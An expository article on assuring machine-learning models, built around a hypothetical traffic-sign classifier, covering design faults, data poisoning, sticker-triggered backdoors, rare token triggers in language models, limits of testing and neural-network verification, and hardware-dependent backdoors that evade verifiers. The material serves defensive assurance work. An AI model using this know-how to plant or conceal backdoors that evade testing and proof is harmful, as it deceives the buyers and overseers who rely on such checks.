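# Assuring that a machine-learning model is free of design faults, poisoned data and tampered code

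## What is being assured: algorithm, data, code and model

Assuring a machine-learning model means using evidence and argument to justify confidence that the model does what its makers and users intend and contains nothing that somebody planted. Its aims come from software assurance, which engineers developed for programs that people write line by line. To make a machine-learning model, a developer instead writes a program that adjusts a large set of numbers until they fit a collection of examples, and those numbers are most of what the customer receives. Faults can come from the developer's choices, the examples, or the code that processes the examples.

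Suppose a carmaker buys a traffic-sign classifier from a supplier. The classifier takes a camera image and returns a type of sign, such as "stop", "speed limit 80", or one of about forty others. The carmaker gets a model file, a small program that loads it, and a test report showing 99% accuracy. Nobody at the carmaker watched the training. In this case, the assurance question is whether the carmaker can responsibly fit the classifier to a car.

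### How training turns data into weights

The supplier starts from labelled examples, pairs (x, y) in which x is a photograph and y is the name of the sign in it. It then picks an architecture, which is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, often millions. Those numbers are the weights, w. For any setting of them the formula f_w turns a photograph into a guess, and a loss function ℓ scores the guess, high for a bad one and low for a good one. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over all n examples small:

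L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The training program begins with random weights. It takes a small batch of photographs, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss on that batch, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats this with the next batch. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L_B(w), where ∇L_B is the slope of the loss on batch B and η is the size of the step. After many thousands of steps, the developer stops the program and saves w to a file.

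Chance comes in at several points. The starting weights are random, so is the order of the photographs, and many training programs also crop or tilt the photographs at random for variety. All this randomness usually flows from a seed, a starting value from which a deterministic routine produces numbers that look random. Fixing the seed makes the run repeatable in principle, though parallel hardware may add up the same numbers in a different order, round them differently and drift to a slightly different result. So the weights depend on everything at once:

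w = T(D, c, s, h)

The training pipeline consists of the data with its labels (D), the training code with its libraries and settings (c), the seed (s) and the hardware (h). Two untampered runs that differ only in the seed will generally produce different weight files with about the same accuracy, so a mismatch between two weight files does not prove that anyone tampered with either.

The algorithm is the method as it could be written on paper, including the architecture, the loss and the update rule. The code is one implementation of that method. The data are the examples used for training. The model is the result of training, a formula with its weights filled in. The supplier's training program may contain no rule about stop signs, so a reviewer could read every line of it, find no error, and still know almost nothing about how the model will treat a stop sign in fog. Reading the weights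 file would not help much either, because it holds millions of numbers without names or comments.

In the car, a separate program loads the weights and applies the formula, often on different hardware. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, notes that operational hardware may store numbers less precisely than training hardware. It recommends running most or all of the tests on operational hardware if possible.

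### The definition for software, and what changes for a model

The established definition of software assurance comes from Instruction No. 4009, a glossary that the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) publishes for federal agencies and their contractors. The April 2015 version defines it as "the level of confidence that software functions as intended and is free of vulnerabilities" (CNSS, 2015). The definition goes on to cover vulnerabilities designed in or inserted, intentionally or not, at any point in the lifecycle.

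The earlier wording, in CNSS's *National Information Assurance (IA) Glossary* (2010), covers vulnerabilities "either intentionally designed into the software or accidentally inserted". Read literally, that leaves out honest design mistakes and deliberate insertions, such as poisoned data and tampered code. The omission was presumably unintended, but it makes the 2015 text the one to use for a trained model. *Software assurance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds a variant in which the software functions "as intended by the purchaser or user". That is the better standard for a bought model, because a model in which the supplier had planted something would still work as the supplier intended.

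Formally, the definition also covers trained models, because CNSS counts programs and their associated data as software, and a model's weights are associated data. Applying the definition to them is difficult in practice.

To show that a model "functions as intended", somebody must be able to state the intention. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, but nobody can write one that defines a stop sign pixel by pixel, so training examples take its place. Dstl treats training data as a partial expression of the requirements, in which example pictures show what counts as a cat. A mistake in the data is therefore a mistake in the requirements, and an attacker who changes the data changes the specification. It is also harder to show that a model is "free of vulnerabilities". A programmer can usually find the lines that contain a software flaw and patch them,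 but a learned flaw may have no such location. The lifecycle of a model begins before anyone writes code for it, with the people who took, published and labelled the photographs, many of whom may never have heard of the supplier.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines AI assurance as the product of practices that can provide "justified confidence" that a system operates in context in a trustworthy way and as claimed. The words "in context" are a useful addition. The same glossary treats a model as one component of an AI system, so good evidence about the sign classifier is not yet evidence about the car, which also has a camera, a braking controller and a driver. NTIA's definition lacks the explicit clause about planted faults in the CNSS definition, which is worth keeping.

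Dstl stresses that confidence is not a guarantee. Some of the evidence for it concerns the process, such as how the supplier chose its data and who could change them, and some concerns the product, mainly tests. Dstl also wants assessors to try to make the system misbehave, and suspects that those who find no negative evidence have not looked hard enough.

### Verification, validation, certification and integrity

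Verification means checking a system against a written specification, by test or by proof. NIST, following the quality standard ISO 9000, defines it as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a thing meets its specified requirements. Validation means checking the system against its intended use. One definition in NIST's *validation* entry, adapted for the 2022 edition of the CNSS glossary, describes it as a measure of whether the system meets a stakeholder's true needs and expectations. Dstl summarises verification as "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right thing?"

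The sign classifier could easily pass verification and fail validation. If the contract asks for 99% accuracy on an agreed set of test photographs, the model may meet that figure and still fail to recognise signs in a country where snow covers them for four months a year. Assurance is a wider judgement that draws on verification, validation and evidence about the supplier's process. It is often set out in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a top-level claim to its evidence and states the assumptions.

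In certification, a body independent of the supplier attests that the model, or the process that produced it, meets stated requirements. The attestation rests on a conformity assessment, which NTIA describes as a demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. A buyer can rely on the certification only for what those requirements cover. If they leave out provenance, the record of where data, code and weights came from and what people did to them, a model may contain a planted fault and still meet every requirement. Machine-learning researchers also use the word "certificate" for a mathematical proof that a property holds for every case within a stated limit, such as every way an attacker could alter up to ten of the training images.

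Integrity is narrower than assurance. In information security, it is a goal alongside confidentiality, which keeps information from people who have no right to see it, and availability, which keeps a system running when users need it. Stealing a copy of the classifier's weights breaches confidentiality but does not affect how it reads signs, whereas tampering with the weights breaches integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines the integrity of an AI system as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour.

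The older definitions cover less. NIST's *integrity* entry repeats the statutory wording about guarding information against improper modification or destruction, and its *data integrity* entry covers unauthorized alteration of data in storage, in processing or in transit. An attacker could post doctored photographs on a public website, and the supplier could later download them as training data. If nobody alters the data set after that, every checksum (a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file) will match. The data then have integrity in NIST's sense, but the model trained on them is compromised. Banerjee and Aarne's definition covers this case, but no definition of integrity covers an honest mistake by the supplier, because nobody made an unauthorized change.

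### Three ways for the sign classifier to be wrong

A design fault is an unintended error in the objective, the selection of data, the architecture, the code or the evaluation. Suppose the supplier photographed most of its stop signs at town junctions and most of its speed-limit signs on open roads. Houses in the picture then predict "stop" rather well, and the training program, which only lowers the loss, settles on weights that respond to the houses instead of the sign. The test photographs came from the same trips, so the model still scores well on them.

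Data poisoning means adding, removing or changing training examples to alter the resulting model. In the second version of the classifier, a few training images show a stop sign with a small yellow sticker and are labelled "speed limit 80". Training on them produces weights that link the sticker to the false label but otherwise classify signs correctly. The number of poisoned images needed has to be measured, and it can be surprisingly low.

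In the third version, the design is sound and the data are clean. The supplier's engineers reviewed the training code and approved it. Someone then altered the build, the step that turns source code into the program that runs, so the program that trained the model did not match the code they had approved.

| Source of fault | Who causes it | Where it enters | What trace it leaves | Who could see that trace |
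|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer, by mistake | Objective, data selection, architecture, code or evaluation | Errors on ordinary inputs from conditions that the training data lacked; a visible skew in the data set | Anyone who tests the model under new conditions; anyone who holds the data |
| Data | An outsider who publishes or submits data, a dishonest labeller, or an insider | Collection, labelling or storage of the training set | The altered examples, for as long as the supplier keeps them; a learned response in the weights; wrong outputs under one rare condition | Whoever holds the training set; less directly, whoever holds the weights; a user only by luck |
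| Code | Someone with access to the source, a library, the build system or the delivery channel | Training program, libraries, compiler, loader or model file | A mismatch between what reviewers approved and what ran or shipped; possibly nothing unusual in the data | Whoever holds both the approved version and a reliable record of the one that ran |

The rows sort faults first by intention and then by location, so accidental errors in data and in code both count as design faults. Examples are a labeller mixing up two signs and a programmer leaving a bug in a library. Direct changes to the weights fit best in the last row, since the attacker edits a file and needs no training examples.

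Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoned data may be harder to deal with than altered code, because security tools can flag a code change while poisoning leaves "no obvious fingerprints" in the finished system. That seems right for someone who has only the finished model, but less clearly so for the supplier, who still has the stickered images on disk and could look at them. The argument also somewhat overstates how easily code changes can be detected. A tool that works by comparison can flag a change only if it has a trusted copy to compare with, and in the third version of the classifier, the source code that the reviewers read is still clean.

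### Backdoors and the NIST taxonomy of attacks

The sticker fault is a backdoor, sometimes called a Trojan, which is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular condition is met. The input pattern or condition that activates it, here the yellow sticker, is the trigger. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In a hypothetical test on 200 photographs of stop signs, the model reads 190 as "speed limit 80" when the sticker is added, an attack success rate of 95%. Without the sticker, it reads 198 of them correctly, an accuracy of 99%. A backdoor needs both figures to be high, because a drop in ordinary accuracy would reveal the backdoor.

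The standard map of such attacks is a NIST report, AI 100-2. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, separate predictive systems such as the sign classifier from generative ones such as chatbots. They then sort attacks by the stage of the lifecycle at which the attacker acts, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems the goals are to break availability, integrity or privacy, where "privacy" also takes in the confidentiality of the model itself. For generative systems they add misuse. They list six capabilities, which translate to the classifier as follows:

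- Training data control: the attacker inserts or modifies some of the photographs.
- Model control: the attacker changes the weights.
- Testing data control: the attacker changes what the camera sees, for instance by putting a sticker on a real sign.
- Label limit: a restriction on the attacker, who can supply photographs but cannot choose their labels. Attacks that work under it go by the name "clean-label".
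- Source code control: the attacker modifies the training code, a third-party library or even the random number generator.
- Query access: the attacker submits images and reads the answers.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data, since the attacker has to plant the pattern and later present it. Presenting it on a public road is easy, because the attacker only has to attach it to a sign. An evasion attack differs in that the attacker alters the input to a model that nobody has tampered with. Vassilev and colleagues mention well-known cases in which altered images made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. A carmaker that saw this happen on the road could not tell from the error alone whether the supplier's model had a backdoor or was just fragile in the way image classifiers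 ordinarily are.

Someone who controls the source code can also insert a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues single out the case in which a customer has outsourced training to a more powerful party, as the carmaker has.

The taxonomy covers only attacks, so its scope is narrower than that of assurance. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and they leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity. The taxonomy therefore covers the sticker, covers the altered build only in part, and leaves out the houses behind the stop signs. An assessor who used it as a complete checklist would miss flaws that cause failures without an adversary, which are presumably the most common kind.

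### Black-box and white-box access

How much an examiner can find out depends on access. With black-box access, the examiner can only query the model, for example by sending in a photograph and getting back an answer. With white-box access, the examiner can also read the weights and architecture. The terms come from the study of attackers, where Vassilev and colleagues define them slightly differently. Their white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, while an attacker who knows the weights but not the training data is "gray-box". They analyse the white-box attacker mainly to test defences against the worst case. In writing about inspecting models for faults, white-box access normally covers only the weights and architecture, and the lack of training data can matter a good deal.

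The carmaker received a model file, so it has what an inspector would call white-box access. If the supplier had kept the model on its own servers and sold its outputs over the internet, the carmaker would have only black-box access. Either kind is enough to expose the first fault, if someone thinks to test the model on a photograph of a stop sign in an empty field. To find the fault involving the sticker, a tester who can only send queries would have to hit on the right sticker by chance, and someone reading the weights would have to recognise a learned response without knowing what triggers it. The supplier, however, could open the training set and find the images. To detect the altered build, the carmaker would need three things that white-box access to the model does not include: the source code that the reviewers approved, a trustworthy record of what the supplier then compiled and ran,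 and a way to compare the two.

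## How this differs from verifying ordinary software

The car that needs the sign classifier also has a braking controller, which programmers wrote line by line. The controller might be required to begin braking within 100 milliseconds if the classifier reports a stop sign in five consecutive frames while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h. Engineers have spent decades learning how to check a program against such a requirement. One of the strictest schemes is aviation's DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers who follow it write requirements, trace each one to the code that fulfils it, review the code, test it against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Under a supplement, DO-333, developers can replace some tests with mathematical proof.

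All of these steps have counterparts for the sign classifier, but the counterparts tend to be weaker. They are weakest at exposing planted behaviour, which the steps for ordinary software do fairly well.

### Requirements, traceability and review

The braking requirement specifies what the controller should do for any speed and any sequence of sign reports. The classifier has no such written requirement, so the training examples have to take its place. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, define a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, but concede that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. If both points are right, much of what goes wrong in a learned model is not strictly a bug, because it contradicts no written specification.

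Developers can still write partial requirements. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson call this step requirement encoding in *Verification of the learned model*, a guidance page from the University of York. Someone who knows both the application and the technology turns intentions into tests and mathematical properties. For the classifier, these might be "at least 99% correct on the agreed photographs" and "a slight change in brightness never changes the answer". Ashmore and colleagues want properties that matter where the model will work. For a self-driving car, they note, robustness to weather matters more than robustness to contrast. But a change in contrast takes one line of mathematics to define and fog takes much more, so developers may be tempted to verify whatever is easy to define.

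DO-178C requires traceability in both directions, so every requirement must lead to some code and every piece of code must lead back to some requirement. The бackward direction is the one that helps against planted faults. A branch that disables the brakes on one particular date traces to no requirement, so a reviewer will question it. In the classifier, the requirement to recognise stop signs traces to the weight file as a whole. Training adjusted the weights jointly for all forty-odd signs, and nobody can pick out the weights that serve no requirement. At best, the supplier can trace requirements to data, for example by listing the photographs that represent stop signs at night.

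Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment, and a model that fails verification goes back to one of the first two stages. A programmer who finds a fault in the braking controller edits a few lines and can usually say what else the edit affects. The classifier's supplier collects more photographs and retrains the model, which may change every weight, so the old model's test results are not strictly evidence about the new one.

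Code review remains useful because the training program, the loader and the libraries are ordinary software with ordinary bugs. It does not extend to the weights, and it covers the program that ran only if the compiler translated the source faithfully. Buyers may also misread a supplier's "validation accuracy", which is a figure that the supplier's own engineers used for tuning. Ashmore and colleagues note that in machine learning "validation" means the development team's own frequent checks during training, not an independent check against the intended use.

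### Structural coverage and neuron coverage

Under DO-178C, developers derive tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code those tests reached. Software whose failure would be more serious needs more thorough coverage. Statement coverage requires tests that execute every statement, so for a line such as `if (stop_sign and speed > 10)`, one test in which the car brakes may be enough. Decision coverage adds a test in which the whole condition is false. At the most critical level, the standard requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which tests show that each part of the condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests achieve that here: both parts true, only the first true, and only the second true.

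If the tests never reach some code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Measuring test coverage therefore gives the reviewer another chance to notice a branch that disables the brakes.

Code coverage gives almost no information about how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program that evaluates the classifier multiplies and adds in the same order for every photograph, so any single picture will execute almost every line. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is one of the network's intermediate values, usually a weighted sum of earlier values passed through a simple function such as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose value rises above a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set. Later researchers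 refined it, for instance by dividing each neuron's range into many sections and counting how many the tests reach.

The analogy with code is loose. A statement in the braking controller has a purpose that someone can describe, whereas a neuron may contribute to many answers, right and wrong. The combination of active neurons also matters. A network of 300 neurons that are each on or off has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10⁹⁰, and a test set can switch on every neuron at some point while producing only a few thousand of those patterns. The yellow sticker could easily act through neurons that ordinary photographs have already "covered".

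Experiments also cast doubt on neuron coverage as a measure of testing. In a short 2019 paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues found that inputs crafted to fool a network are spread throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse in it. They concluded that when coverage-guided tools find faults, it is probably because the tools search for fooling inputs, not because of the coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues used a test generator to increase neuron coverage. The tests with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural and leaned towards particular output classes, so a carmaker learns very little from a supplier's report of 98% neuron coverage.

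### Where the right answers come from

A test needs an oracle, an independent source of the right answer. The tester can work out the answer for the braking controller from the requirement, but somebody has to look at the photograph to supply the answer for the classifier. That is usually good enough for a clear picture of a stop sign, but labelling each photograph takes work, and the labels may not be independent. If one firm labelled both the training and the test photographs and confused two similar signs throughout, a model that learned the confusion will score perfectly on the test photographs of those signs. Other tasks have no easy oracle. For example, nobody can look at an aircraft bearing and tell how long it will last.

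Testers have three ways around this. *DeepXplore* ran several models on the same input and treated disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong. This fails when the models share an error, as they might if they all learned from the same poisoned public data. Metamorphic testing checks whether a model's answers relate to one another as they should, without needing to know the correct answers. Testers can also write a program that checks each answer automatically, which sounds the most objective of the three.

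Automatic checks can also be wrong, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code and writes a fix, which is then checked with tests the model never sees. These tests had already been reviewed more closely than most, because in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept the 500 that seemed fair.

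For an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details. One set tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining seven had various other faults.

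OpenAI picked problems that a model had struggled with, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set, though the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the 500. It matters more for assurance that this selection favors finding tests that reject correct programs, since those turn up among problems that models fail. Tests that accept incorrect programs would mostly turn up among problems that models pass, which the audit did not examine.

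OpenAI also found that the test set had leaked into training. All three models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks scores on the benchmark, now carries the label "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken too. A carmaker that tests its classifier on a well-known public set of road signs should at least ask whether the supplier trained the classifier on that set.

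### What failure-free tests can establish

Suppose that the oracle is perfect. Let p be the probability that the model fails on an input drawn at random from the conditions in which it will work. The chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

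If the carmaker tests 3,000 photographs of stop signs and the classifier reads none of them as a speed limit, the rate of that error is below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each pass ten stop signs a day could still misread up to 100 of them daily. To lower the bound to one in a million, the carmaker needs three million correctly labeled photographs and no failures.

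The tests must also be independent, so 3,000 frames from a video of the same ten signs count for little more than ten tests. Most importantly, the bound holds only for inputs like those tested. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that the failing inputs a tester finds give only a lower bound on how many exist, while security needs an upper bound. The 3/n rule does give an upper bound, but only on how often failures occur in ordinary use. An attacker chooses the input, so the rule does not limit the failures an attacker can find or plant.

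The gap between the two is easiest to calculate for a language model, which reads text as a series of tokens, words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 and a backdoor whose trigger is three particular tokens in a row. At any given position in random text, the probability of the trigger is

(1/50,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

A billion random prompts of 1,000 tokens each contain about 10¹² positions. The expected number of appearances is therefore 0.008, and the chance that the trigger appears even once is under 1%. A tester would need about 125 billion such prompts to expect a single appearance. After a billion clean prompts, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate on random prompts below three in a billion, and this is perfectly true, since the actual rate is about eight in a trillion. It is no help against someone who knows the three tokens and types them. (Real prompts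 are not random, so a trigger of common words would turn up sooner. An attacker would presumably avoid common words.)

Testers can find more failures by searching for inputs that cause them than by trying random inputs. Kohli and colleagues report that this adversarial testing found failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to uncover or might have missed. Some of their maze-navigating agents matched human performance on average but failed completely on surprisingly simple mazes. However, a search that finds no failures shows little unless the search was strong. Many models that looked robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones.

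### Proving a property of a network

A proof about the braking controller can cover every speed and every sequence of sign reports. For a network, the property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define it for a fixed input x*, to which the network gives class c. Write fᵢ(x) for the network's score for class i, so that the highest score wins. The network is locally robust at x* with radius ε if

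f_c(x) − fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every class i and every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε

There are several ways to measure the distance ‖x − x*‖. A common choice for images is the largest change in any single pixel value. The definition avoids the oracle problem by comparing the network's outputs with c, its own output at x*. A network that classifies a stop sign as "speed limit 80" throughout the neighbourhood is therefore locally robust there, even though it is wrong.

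Trying every image in the neighbourhood is hopeless. A colour photograph of 30 by 30 pixels consists of 2,700 numbers, and if each may stay as it is or move one step up or down, there are 3²⁷⁰⁰ images to try, a number with nearly 1,300 digits. Verifiers calculate with whole ranges of values at once. The simplest method is interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every quantity through the network. A toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, is enough to show how it works:

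y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1. Adding the ReLUs' upper limits gives y ≤ 2.

The true maximum is 1. Raising x₁ never lowers y, so the maximum occurs at x₁ = 1, where y = x₂ + (1 − x₂) = 1 for any x₂. The interval bound is too high because separate intervals ignore the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same x₂. The first ReLU reaches 1 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = 0, so they can't both reach 1 at once.

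Branch and bound reduces this slack by splitting the problem. If x₂ is at most 0.5, the first ReLU is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1. If x₂ is at least 0.5, the first is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5. So y ≤ 1.5 in both halves. Splitting the range of x₂ into k equal pieces gives a bound of 1 + 1/k, and the verifier keeps splitting until the bound is tight enough to prove the required property. One split is enough to prove y ≤ 1.8, but no number of splits can prove y ≤ 0.9, so for that requirement the verifier should look for a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.3.

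A verifier is sound if it confirms only true properties, and complete if it can confirm every true property. Interval propagation without splitting is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot confirm that y ≤ 1.8, even though this is true.

A verifier can also split on the neurons, treating each ReLU as either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it gives zero). In the toy network, if both are active, y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The other three cases also give at most 1, so checking four cases proves the exact maximum. With 300 neurons there may be 2³⁰⁰ cases, although many are usually impossible or easy to dismiss together. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that splits only when it has to. It also contains the standard hardness result, that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to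 check, but nobody knows a method that can always find a counterexample, or show that there isn't one, in reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The result holds because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let a, b and c be 0 for false and 1 for true. Then 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose a network adds up m such expressions, one per clause, and uses a few extra neurons to force the inputs to be 0 or 1. It can output m only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output ever reaches m could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this type, and these puzzles are famously hard.

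The result concerns the worst case, and many real instances are much easier. In one respect, a feed-forward ReLU network is simpler than ordinary code. It is a fixed formula without loops, so a complete method always finishes in principle. A program with loops may run forever, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop.

### Current verifiers

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,373 instances in the main track, where an instance is a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs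 and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines branch and bound with limits that are linear functions of the inputs, which preserves much of the dependence that plain intervals lose. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Weights | Instances | Proved | Disproved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
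| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first verified the small ACAS Xu networks, some instances took days and some never finished, whereas three tools have now settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes each. ACAS Xu is also the easiest case to specify. Its five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft, so an engineer can write a property that covers a meaningful region of the sky. A set of control problems with two to six inputs requires a safety property to hold over the entire range of states, and the best tools settled all 12 of those instances, half of them by proof. Nobody has an equivalent specification for networks that take pixels as input.

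The difficulty of an instance depends on more than the network's size. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, but some of its 18 instances let only a single pixel change. The 94% also depends on time limits and on which instances were selected. The designers of several benchmarks removed instances that were too easy, so the figure does not directly measure the share of practical problems that a verifier could settle. The benchmarks include no language models of current commercial size, which have many billions of weights. The closest is a set of 1,080 questions about sentence classification, in which the network being verified has about 4,000 weights and receives a 30-number summary of each sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the summary.

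The traffic-sign row is the most relevant to the carmaker and the least encouraging. It covers three compact classifiers of German road signs, in which most or all weights can take only two values. Their designers took three photographs for each classifier and let every pixel change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 (presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255). No tool proved that the answer would stay the same in any of these cases. The most accurate of the three classifies 96.45% of German test photographs correctly, so a classifier can score well in ordinary testing even if changes of this size can alter its answer.

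Verifiers are also software, and they have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 955 incorrect or unsupported results from one tool, which its developer blames largely on a late mistake. They recorded fewer from seven other tools, including one from the winner. False proofs are the hardest errors to catch. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, far more than any other tool. Those proofs may be correct, since no other tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most instances with known counterexamples, and they say the benchmark may not reveal an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

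### From real numbers to the deployed program

Most of these proofs concern a formula over real numbers, but the car computes with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, and in double precision as 1. The result also depends on the order of operations. In double precision, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A network adds many terms, and on parallel hardware their order can vary in use, as it does in training.

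Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this is a practical problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, by efficiently finding inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. Szász and colleagues argue that making the verifier's own arithmetic more careful is not enough, because the verifier still proves something about the real-number formula, and the deployed network is a different mathematical object. They proved that a method can bound the formula correctly and fail to bound what the hardware computes. They also built networks whose behaviour changes in response to features of the computing environment, such as the precision and order of operations, rather than a trigger in the input. Every verifier they tested missed this.

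Szász and colleagues expect proofs about deployed networks to be significantly harder to compute, and mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible alternative. Since 2026 the competition's organisers have compromised by running every claimed counterexample on one fixed version of the software and neither penalising nor fully accepting those that fall short by less than 10⁻⁴. They acknowledge that any standard of validity for these borderline cases depends on the implementation. This gives the carmaker more reason to follow Dstl's advice to test on the hardware that will go into the car.

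### Why a proof of local robustness does not exclude a backdoor

The sticker backdoor can still be there even if the supplier has proved the classifier locally robust at 10,000 photographs, on the exact hardware in the car. Each proof covers small changes to one photograph, and Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list all the natural inputs that would need such a proof. The sticker also makes a large change to a few pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, turning a red pixel yellow might raise its green value by 0.7, while proofs for colour photographs typically allow changes of a few hundredths at most.

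Widening the neighbourhood until it includes the sticker does not work. At a radius of 0.5, a grey image with every value at 0.5 lies in the neighbourhood of every photograph. A classifier that was robust at that radius around both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign would have to give the grey image both labels, so no classifier that tells the two signs apart can be robust around both.

The carmaker could instead request a proof that, for example, the answer for this photograph stays "stop" whatever appears in a certain patch of 4 by 4 pixels. Such a proof would rule out every sticker of that size in that place on that photograph. But a 30 by 30 image has 729 places for the patch, and there are other photographs, other patch sizes and triggers that are not patches, such as a faint tint over the whole picture. The verifier can rule out only the kinds of trigger that somebody thought to specify.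 By contrast, a reviewer of the braking controller can notice a branch that no requirement explains without having guessed the date on which it disables the brakes.

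## Finding faults of design and implementation

A model can have faults that no attacker planted. The supplier in the running example could have honest staff, clean data and an untampered build, and still deliver a classifier that responds to houses instead of signs. These mistakes are easier to study than planted faults, because the people who make them often ask for help in public.

### Which mistakes developers report

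Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, sorted 375 faults in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) into 92 types. They read 1,059 programmers' questions, bug reports and code changes from the websites Stack Overflow and GitHub, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. The types fall under five headings:

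- Model: the wrong kind or structure of network, such as too many layers.
- Tensors and inputs: arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, type or format.
- Training: the largest heading, which takes in data, preprocessing, the loss function, training settings and evaluation.
- GPU usage: mistakes in handling the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic.
- API: calls to a software library that break its designers' rules.

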